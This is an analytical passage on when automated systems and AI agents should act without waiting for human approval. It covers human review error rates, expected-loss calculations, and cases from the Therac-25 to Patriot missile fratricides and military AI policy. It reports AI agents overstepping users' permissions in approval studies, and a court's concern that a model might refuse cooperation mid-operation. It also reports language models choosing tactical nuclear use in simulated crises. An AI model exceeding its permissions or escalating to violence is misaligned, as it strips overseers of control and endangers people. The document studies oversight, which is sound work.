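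Other people have done better at the same kind of task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time accepted 40.3% of those in which the agent overstepped and refused the rest. Others wrote permission rules beforehand. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, with a margin of error from 10 to 40. Rules scripted by untrained users can evidently work less well than live decisions by similar users.

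People's decisions also depend on what a request shows them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests to run a single command. Most single commands are probably harmless, which would explain part of the gap, but a plan is also easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble between AI agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, users had let actions through without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, such as the name of a set-up script but not what the script would do.

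People's standards can also drift over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents may have improved, which would justify the higher approval rate, but the data contain no direct measure of the code's quality. The drop in comments suggests less careful reading, though planting errors in the code would have tested this better.

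### A machine that kept pausing, and a list of targets

Operators learned to dismiss warnings long before AI agents existed. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When it detected a minor fault, it paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to an investigation of the accidents, operators could do this five times before they had to reset the machine. Many error messages were only a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

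*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs an accident in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. An operator corrected a typing mistake, started the treatment, and saw the machine stop with "Malfunction 54". The display showed a large underdose, so she pressed "P" to restart the beam. The patient had probably already received about a hundred times the prescribed dose in less than a second, and he was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not hear or see him. He died five months later.

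She could not have prevented the first burst, and everything she could observe supported pressing "P". Three weeks later, the same message appeared while she was treating another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she ran into the room when she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. He also died, but the hospital's physicist took the machine out of service at once. She and the physicist worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when an operator edited the prescription quickly. The manufacturer's engineers had failed to reproduce it after the first accident.

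People found the Therac-25's fault once they had good evidence and time to investigate, but a simple hardware safeguard would have made their vigilance unnecessary. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but there it only blew fuses, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

Much less is certain about how the Israeli army approved targets in Gaza than about what the Therac-25 operator did, which nobody disputes. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an article for +972 magazine, that the army had used an AI system with little human oversight to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. In the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), an unnamed source said that officers were often a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds making sure that each target was a man before authorising a bombing. According to +972, as cited in a Philadelphia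 Inquirer column (2024), the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

The army replied that the computer's data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. In a statement the *Guardian* published, it also denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Such a rule could exist and still fail if officers had too many targets to examine. Records of how long each review took and how many targets officers rejected would help settle the dispute. If the source is right, the check could not have caught any man whom the system wrongly identified, because it only confirmed that the target was male. A list of suspects also doesn't in itself require officers to decide within seconds.

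### Estimating error rates for a particular task

The studies above give miss rates from 40% to 86% for people approving an AI agent's actions, so a figure from one setting is not a reliable guide to another. An organisation needs its own estimates of the share of real emergencies its people miss and the share of harmless events they treat as emergencies. Old incident records are a poor source for both, since emergencies are rare and some misses never come to light.

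The better method is to plant test cases in ordinary work, as Anthropic did. Its testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only the text of the request changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The tests should come unannounced and at different points in a shift, including after a long run of routine requests, and late answers should count as misses.

Measuring false trips requires harmless cases that look alarming. Turan's collection includes a command that deletes a folder the software can easily rebuild. Several people should agree on the right answer to each case beforehand, and cases they dispute should be counted separately. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the reviewer shares the case author's tolerance for risk.

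If an AI gives advice, the procedure used by Hua and colleagues measures the accuracy of the person, the AI and the pair on the same cases, as well as how many errors the AI corrected and how many it introduced. People may cling to an answer they gave before seeing the advice, so some trials should show the advice immediately, as in real use. The screen should also be tested separately. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts in different layouts, which separates the effect of layout from that of information.

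Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A team that misses 6 of 40 planted emergencies has a measured miss rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. Even a team that catches all 20 could have a true miss rate as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests with no misses. If a small team faced that many within a few weeks, emergencies would no longer be rare for its members, and they would probably catch more of them than in normal work. Spreading the tests over many people and months keeps them rare, but the estimate may then be out of date by the time it is precise.

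## Compare the expected losses

A planner who has estimated how often a person errs or answers too late, and how often a script errs, can calculate which does less harm on average. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a simple criterion for this based on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Some acts arguably ought to wait for a person whatever the result, but expected loss is a reasonable guide for many emergency responses.

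Sheridan and Parasuraman count the costs and benefits of correct decisions as well as the costs of misses and false trips. A simpler version measures each error against the correct response to the same event, so that only errors cost anything. If p is the chance that an emergency is real, the average loss per event is:

Loss = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-trip rate × cost of a false trip

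Suppose a company's software reports suspicious logins, and 2% of them are real intrusions. The company can respond by cutting a server off from the network. Missing an intrusion costs $1,000,000 on average, and cutting off a server needlessly costs $5,000 in lost work. A script misses 5% of the intrusions and cuts off a server for 10% of the harmless logins. For a person, those rates are 2% and 1%.

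Out of 1,000 suspicious logins, 20 are real intrusions and 980 are harmless. The script misses one intruder, which costs $1,000,000, and cuts off the server unnecessarily 98 times, which costs $490,000, for an average loss of $1,490 per login. The person's misses cost an average of $400 per login and unnecessary cutoffs cost $49, for a total of $449. Because this person makes fewer errors of both kinds, the script can have the lower expected loss only by being faster, whatever the costs or the value of p.

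When each side is better at avoiding one kind of error, the script is the better choice if:

p × cost of a miss × (person's miss rate − script's miss rate) > (1 − p) × cost of a false trip × (script's false-trip rate − person's false-trip rate)

The left side is the expected loss the script avoids by missing fewer emergencies, and the right side is the expected loss it adds by tripping falsely more often. The error rates and p must refer to the same set of events. A planner who measured false trips among suspicious logins but took p from all logins would far underestimate how often a suspicious login is an emergency.

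### When the person may be late

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion covers the accuracy of decisions and leaves out their speed. To include speed, let q be the probability that the person does not act within the time window. A late person misses every real emergency and causes no false trips, which has the same effect as having no response at all. In the example, that costs 2% of $1,000,000, or $20,000 per login. The person's average loss is then a mixture:

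Loss = (1 − q) × $449 + q × $20,000

The script does better than the person once q passes about 5.3%. At 10%, the person's expected loss is about $2,404, compared with the script's $1,490. Better judgement could not close that gap, because someone who never made a wrong decision but was late one time in ten would still cost $2,000 per login. If a miss were more expensive, the 5.3% threshold would fall, but not below about 3%. A person who is late less often than that does better than this script however much a miss costs.

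Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found the same pattern in a simulated factory where two computer programs made the decisions. Parts on a conveyor passed a camera and reached a gate 400 milliseconds later. If no decision had arrived by then, the part went through by default. One program always decided correctly, and the other made mistakes that added 0.84 to the loss per part, in the simulation's units. Once the delay reached 400 milliseconds, both programs had a loss of 7.52 per part, because every decision came too late. Just short of the deadline, a more punctual program could even do better than a more accurate one. When Shin and colleagues made the accurate program's delay vary by up to 50 milliseconds around 360, it was late for 30% of parts and its loss was 2.06 per part, against 1.83 for the less accurate program.

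The choice is often between a slow, careful person and a fast machine that misses more. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated 73 attacks on a large company's systems. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could immediately isolate machines and dismiss alerts it classified as harmless, the company contained 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes. The model took about 16 containment actions a day, two of them against harmless activity such as an engineer handling an incident.

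The person contains 32 attacks and the machine at most 17. But if an attacker needs about 29 minutes to do serious harm, only about half of the person's containments come in time, which is no better than the machine's maximum. If the attacker needed less time, the machine would probably do better than the person. The result depends on review delays that Canale drew from an assumed distribution of working hours, so it illustrates the trade-off better than it predicts any company's results.

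### When false trips are expensive

Now suppose the server handles the company's payments, and cutting it off by mistake costs $200,000. The script's expected loss rises from $1,490 to $20,600 per login, slightly more than the $20,000 expected loss with no response at all. The person who is late 10% of the time has an expected loss of only about $4,124, because that person seldom cuts off the server by mistake.

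If the person is late 10% of the time, the script is better as long as a false trip costs less than about $15,250. That is only three times the original figure, and the cost of the same action can easily vary that much between a quiet night and a busy afternoon. A planner may therefore need one arrangement for the payment server and another for the rest, or a script that runs only outside business hours.

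Automation can also warn a person without acting. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares automatic braking with a warning when the car ahead slows sharply. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and that the driver has not braked. A warning also requires the driver to respond in time. If the computer recognises both 90% of the time and drivers heed 70% of warnings, braking prevents 90% of the accidents and warnings prevent 63%. Both systems act needlessly equally often, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning mostly annoys the driver, who may then start to distrust the system.

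Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. An automatic brake doesn't have to leave time for the driver to react, so it can wait longer and act on better evidence. Designers comparing a warning with an automatic action should therefore let each one trigger at its own best moment, or the automatic action will look more error-prone than it has to be.

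### A hold as a third option

The company can also script a hold that freezes the suspicious account when the trigger fires but leaves the server running, giving a person time to decide whether to cut the server off. A needless hold costs $500.

The calculation assumes that the hold has the same trigger as the script, so it catches 95% of intruders and fires on 10% of harmless logins. It also assumes that the hold always gives the person enough time to decide and prevents harm while it lasts. Finally, it assumes that the person then misses 2% of the intruders and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless cases, and that these errors are independent of the script's.

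An intruder gets through if the hold does not fire, which happens 5% of the time, or if it fires and the person mistakenly releases the account, which happens in 2% of the remaining 95%. The combined chance is 6.9%, for an expected loss of $1,380 per login. Needless holds add $49. The risk that the person wrongly confirms a needless hold adds about $5 per login if a false trip costs $5,000, and $196 if it costs $200,000.

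| Arrangement | Loss per login if a false trip costs $5,000 | Loss per login if a false trip costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Script | $1,490 | $20,600 |
| Person, always in time | $449 | $2,360 |
| Person, late 10% of the time | $2,404 | $4,124 |
| Hold, then an unhurried decision | $1,434 | $1,625 |

When false trips are expensive, the hold does better than even a person who always acts in time, because both the trigger and the person have to be wrong before the server goes down needlessly. When false trips are cheap, the hold beats the script by only $56 per login, because the person saves $436 in needless interruptions but loses $380 by releasing some real intruders. The script would be better if the person released more than about 2.3% of real intruders, if a needless hold cost more than about $1,070, or if the hold failed to gain enough time in as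 few as three cases in a thousand.

Researchers worked out how to value such delays well before AI agents were common. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) deals with software that has to choose between deciding for itself and asking a person who may not answer. Its method combines the quality of each party's decisions, the chance that each will respond by a given time, the loss from waiting, and the benefits and drawbacks of an action that moves the deadline back. For instance, a program arranging a meeting could postpone it while waiting for its owner's reply.

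The same calculation helps to decide when a machine should stop waiting for a person and act. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance of an answer in that minute, multiplied by the amount the person's judgement would save, exceeds the cost of the delay. In the example, the person's judgement saves $1,041 per login compared with the script's. If there is a 5% chance of an answer in the next minute, waiting is worthwhile if that minute costs less than about $52. Because the rule covers only the next minute, a machine following it can stop waiting too soon when an answer is much more likely a little later, for example when a shift is about to start.

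### Who should decide during a takeoff

So far, the chance of being late has been a fixed number, but during a takeoff it changes within seconds. If an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates along the runway, the pilot must either stop or take off on the remaining power. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below the takeoff decision speed, called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway.

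A computer could apply this rule instantly, but the rule assumes that the engine has really failed. Inagaki (2003) notes in *Adaptive Automation* that a sensor can raise a false alert and that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss given that an alert has sounded, allowing for false alerts, misunderstandings, and pilots who hesitate because they cannot tell whether the engine has failed. He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should make it if the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should make it if the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

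This fits the formula. Far below V1, a second's hesitation does little harm because plenty of runway remains, so the pilot's chance of recognising a false alert is worth more than a faster response. Near V1, a pilot who hesitates may start to brake with too little runway left. In terms of the earlier example, q rises as the aircraft accelerates, and at some point it outweighs the pilot's better judgement. The proof does not give the speed at which control should pass from pilot to automation, and an airline would need reliable estimates of error rates and losses to find it.

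Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the decision with the pilot throughout. An "Engine failure" message in the cockpit means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under severe time pressure. He showed that pilots could keep the decision only if the display directly indicated whether to go or abort. But in experiments he ran with Yuji Takae and Neville Moray in 1999, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority between the person and the computer did.

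### What can reverse the answer

An expected loss of $1,490 looks more certain than it is, because every number used to calculate it is an estimate. In the original case, a false trip costs $5,000 and the person is late 10% of the time, which gives an expected loss of $1,490 for the script and $2,404 for the person. The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the person to become the better choice.

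| Estimate | Value in the example | The person becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events that are real emergencies | 2% | Below 0.66% |
| Script's miss rate | 5% | Above 9.6% |
| Script's false-trip rate | 10% | Above 29% |
| Cost of a false trip | $5,000 | Above $15,250 |
| Cost of a miss | $1,000,000 | Below $328,000 |
| How often the person is late | 10% | Below 5.3% |

An estimate that falls slightly on the wrong side of one of these lines does little damage, because the two losses are almost equal there. Errors of several times matter more, and they are often possible when estimating rare events.

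Suppose the company finds three real intrusions among 1,000 suspicious logins. The best estimate of p is 0.3%, which favours the person. But with so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.06% to 0.9%, a range that includes values on both sides of the break-even point. The person's miss rate is just as hard to estimate from a small test, and a person who always responds in time does better than the script only if that rate is below about 7%. Estimating the script's miss rate requires separate trials. Sheridan wrote in 2002, about an older list of what people and machines do best, that the data needed to use it depend on context and are "mostly unavailable".

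#### Changing conditions

Even a carefully measured error rate can become outdated. Canale tested a classifier for detecting malicious programs. It wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar developers' tools and 29.9% of those built with tools absent from its training data, a rate more than 300 times as high. In the example, the answer changes if the script's false-trip rate rises from 10% to only 29%. A company-wide software update could cause that rise overnight, while the script kept using the same threshold.

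The person's rates change too, often because of workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which people classified objects as hostile or not in two-minute rounds. The results roughly matched a model in which each decision takes 12 seconds, so a person can finish ten per round. The system labelled the rest almost at random, which raised the error rates. In a real emergency, those decisions would be late. With eleven tasks instead of ten, one in eleven, or about 9%, goes undecided, which is enough to make the login reviewer worse than the script instead of better. A planner who measured the person's performance on a quiet day would therefore choose the wrong arrangement for a busy one.

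#### Opponents who learn

The formula assumes that emergencies arrive at random. But an intruder can study the defence, so the script's past miss rate is a poor guide to its future one. Canale let a simulated attacker see a model's verdicts and try again. Within eight tries, the attacker got the weaker of two models to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had not dismissed at first. The stronger model dismissed 17% within four tries. When fixed rules limited which alerts the models could dismiss, these figures fell to 30% and 8%. In the example, the script loses its advantage if its miss rate rises from 5% to 9.6%. Any of the four dismissal rates would push it past that point if intruders had a comparable chance to practise.

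Replacing the script with a person doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can also choose a holiday or the middle of the night, when q is highest. They can also cause false trips on purpose. If every suspicious login takes the payment server offline, an outsider can stop the company's sales with a few suspicious login attempts, without breaking in. A hold is more valuable against such an attacker, because provoking one does much less damage than taking the server offline.

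#### Errors that go together

If a script misses 5% of emergencies and the person backing it up misses 2%, only one emergency in a thousand will get past both, provided their errors are independent. If the person relaxes because the script has not triggered, the combined miss rate could be close to 5%, fifty times as high.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes how people respond less to an alarm as false alarms become more common, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, and rely less on its silence as misses become more common. The person backing up a script is therefore likely to become more complacent as the script misses less.

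The cry-wolf effect could seriously weaken the hold. Out of 1,000 suspicious logins, 98 harmless ones and 19 intruders trigger it, so about five holds in six are needless. A person who keeps releasing harmless accounts may start to release real intruders too. If that person released 10% of intruders instead of 2%, the loss would be $2,954 per login, almost twice the script's. At the 40% miss rate that one experiment found among people approving AI agents' actions, it would be about $8,650.

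The script and the person may also err on the same events because they see the same misleading evidence, and testing them separately cannot reveal this overlap. With the hold, shared errors can reduce missed intruders but increase false trips. If the person would have missed only intruders that the trigger misses anyway, the total miss rate is 5%, compared with 6.9% if their errors are independent. But if every harmless login that fools the person also sets off the hold, the server goes down needlessly ten times as often as it would with independent errors. At $200,000 per false trip, the loss per login then rises from $1,625 to about $3,009, and a person who is always in time becomes the better choice at $2,360.

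## Decide which acts must wait for a person

Many people would object to a script that kills, even if they accepted the calculation of expected loss. They think some acts need live consent, meaning that a person judges the particular case and agrees before anything happens. Weapons are a hard test of that view, with nuclear launch the extreme case, because errors kill people and there can be very little time to decide.

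### Reasons to insist on consent

The moral argument is that killing is acceptable only if a person has considered whether the particular target should die and will answer for the decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, since its programmers and commanders do not control its choices and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unjust.

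The argument holds even if the machine is more accurate than a soldier, so following it could mean more civilian deaths. Suppose an automatic system wrongly kills three civilians in every 1,000 engagements and soldiers kill five. Requiring a soldier's decision would then mean two more wrongful deaths per 1,000 engagements, and people living near the fighting might well prefer the machine. Anyone who holds the moral view has to say how many extra deaths consent is worth, or argue that the machine would not do as well in a real war.

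Other arguments for requiring a person's consent are really doubts about the numbers. A fatal error can't be undone, unlike a needless server shutdown, so the opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues for rules that separate reversible acts from irreversible ones. But a planner can already give a fatal error a very heavy weight, and letting a missile hit a ship is as irreversible as shooting down the wrong aircraft. Irreversibility is a reason to wait for a person only where waiting wrongly would do less harm than acting wrongly.

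A false alarm may be unlike any seen before, and a script's measured error rates would not cover it. A person can at least ask whether the alarm makes sense.

### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer who received the warnings. He could not launch anything himself, but he reported to superiors who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a malfunction. In later interviews he said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had picked nothing up. He also said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds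 for rocket flames.

Petrov used knowledge about how wars start that the satellites' software lacked, although its designers could have required radar confirmation or a minimum number of missiles.

Petrov's success is weak evidence of how often people get such decisions right. He thought that colleagues with a purely military training might have passed the alarm on. His superiors might also have doubted it, so nobody knows whether a war would have followed. American officers correctly dismissed false warnings in November 1979, when data from a training exercise appeared on live screens, and in June 1980, when a computer chip failed. But three correct decisions out of three are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. No real attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have had the same perfect record. These cases are therefore some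 evidence of how people handle false alarms, but not of whether they would recognize a real attack.

Expected loss also favours waiting for a person before a nuclear launch, at least for a country with submarines that can survive a first strike. Retaliation saves few lives once the missiles are in the air. The threat of it exists to deter the attack beforehand, and the submarines maintain that threat however long leaders take to decide. Such a country loses relatively little by answering late, while a launch triggered by a false alarm could kill hundreds of millions of people.

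Leaders who fear dying in the first minutes of an attack have more reason to hurry. The Soviet Union responded to this fear by building Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership went silent. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviets considered a version without the crew but decided against it.

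### When a person would be too late, or no use

Missile defence leaves much less time for a decision. If a ship's radar first sees a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, the crew have about 75 seconds if it flies at the speed of sound and about 25 if it flies three times as fast, and several missiles may arrive together. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew never shot at the missiles, and the ship's close-in gun, which could have fired automatically, was on standby. In this kind of defence, a commander has to consent earlier, by switching on the automatic mode for a certain place and period.

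A person can also approve an action in time and contribute nothing, like the officers in Gaza who reportedly spent twenty seconds on each target. In an example without AI from The Cipher Brief, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, and Americans called "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. The article argues that this is the worst of both options because the approval slows the work and adds no safety.

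Hollow approval does provide someone to blame. The column in The Straits Times cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared the person in such a system to a car's crumple zone, because that person absorbs the legal and moral impact when the whole system fails. Hollow approval doesn't meet the moral argument for consent either, because nobody has judged the case.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that human judgement works better in designing a system and setting its rules than in overriding it at the last second. His example is a white van in a combat zone that weak intelligence has linked to a threat. Soldiers would look at how and when the van moves and how close it is to known dangers. If these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model.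 If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition formed under stress. Santoro does not think novel situations justify the override, because he sees no reason why one overloaded operator would handle them better than a model trained on extensive data.

Santoro argues that commanders should decide before the fighting, as a matter of policy, how much risk to civilians to accept in order to miss fewer threats. Operators would leave individual targets to the system and watch for signs that it was failing as a whole. Everyone from the engineer to the senior leader would be accountable, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, as military law already provides for soldiers. This answers Sparrow directly, but it spreads responsibility over people who never considered the particular victim.

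Santoro limits his claim about overrides to operators who have no more information than the system. Petrov had the same warning as the computer, but he also understood what a first strike would look like. Watching for a failing pattern also requires many engagements, so it can't prevent an error in a decision a country makes once. Ramos (2026) takes the other side in *We Shot the Wrong People*, starting from his Ranger platoon's 2009 firefight in Afghanistan.

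The upstream work also has to happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system, Santoro's operators cannot notice that it is failing.

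### An airliner and two friendly jets

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's recorded data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time after takeoff | What happened |
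|---|---|
| Within the first minute | The ship's radar detects the aircraft and starts tracking it |
| About 3 minutes | After a stray identification signal, the crew label it an F-14 fighter, and the captain begins to treat it as a threat |
| 4 to 6 minutes | The aircraft does not answer radio warnings. The captain has planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but holds back |
| About 7 minutes | Crew members report that it is descending towards the ship, and the captain authorises firing |
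| Less than a minute later | Missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board |

The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing all the way. Fogarty concluded that the equipment had worked, and that stress and fixation on the expected attack may have led the crew to distort what they read. The captain decided in less than four minutes and relied on what the crew told him. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

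A program that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude could have exposed the error. But a fully scripted response might have done worse than the captain. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 nautical miles would have killed the same people sooner. Waiting was also harder because the captain of the Stark had failed to fire the year before and lost 37 of his crew.

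Early on March 23, 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile based on its flight path. The aircraft's identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a power failure. The battery's crew had no direct link to headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

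On April 2, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, so switching off the automation would have weakened that defense. But the board found the operating procedure too automatic for airspace with many friendly aircraft and recommended more oversight and control by operators.

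A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner or the Tornado, since a person approved both shots. Independent evidence might have saved them, such as an air traffic controller's confirmation or headquarters' information on friendly flights. For human approval to be a useful check, planners have to give the approver such evidence and enough time to use it.

### What the rules require

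The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, though Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon can waive this review for an urgent military need.

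The Department of Defense does not require the senior review for systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target materiel, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. A weapon that can't complete its task within the time and area its commander intended has to stop or ask an operator before continuing.

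"Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The article also raises the question of how long an operator's consent lasts. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter during the twenty minutes before the drones arrive, the current wording leaves it unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

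On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the best guide to current policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should also cover the software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them. People still tend to apply the definition only to the drone or missile.

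Congress may go further than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators can supervise and stop these systems, and that the military record how they select targets and log near misses. It would also forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so a president could make the decision personally while relying on a machine for most of the reasoning.

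Other governments use different phrases. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, according to the Australian Army's site The Cove. NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgement and care. None of these phrases specifies how much time or evidence the person must have.

Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), national security adviser Jake Sullivan called it the first such statement by the United States and China. It is a political statement with no means of verification, and it does not cover AI in the warning systems that would inform the leaders.

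#### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may set its own limits on how its AI is used. In January the Pentagon had adopted a policy that, according to the Arms Control Association, requires companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Unlike Sparrow's argument, his is about error rates, so it would weaken as models improved.

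The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for speaking out. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the court thought the government could reasonably fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. This report calls that kind of failure a miss, and the error Anthropic feared a false trip.

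The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk, and the company has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, not whether a weapon may kill without a person's consent.

### When both sides respond automatically

When two armed opponents both use automated responses, one side's response can trigger the other's. Suppose a radar mistakes a patrol aircraft for a missile and a script shoots it down. The other side's script, which fires on any battery that attacks its aircraft, then destroys the battery. The first side is now really under attack, so its next alarm is correct even though its first was false. Both scripts have worked as designed. If each response takes two seconds, the two sides can exchange ten in twenty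 seconds, probably before either country's leaders have heard of the first.

Whether the exchange grows depends on the size of the responses. If each side answers with 1.5 times the force it received, the tenth response is about 58 times as large as the original incident; at 0.8 times, it is about a tenth as large. Neither side can predict the result, because it depends on rules the other keeps secret. Trading programs have set off similar spirals in financial markets, where market operators can at least halt trading for everyone. The formula for expected loss is also unreliable here, because it treats the chance of a real emergency as given, while these scripts create real emergencies by responding to false ones.

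Language models would make the responses even harder to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline, the condition that matters most in an emergency.

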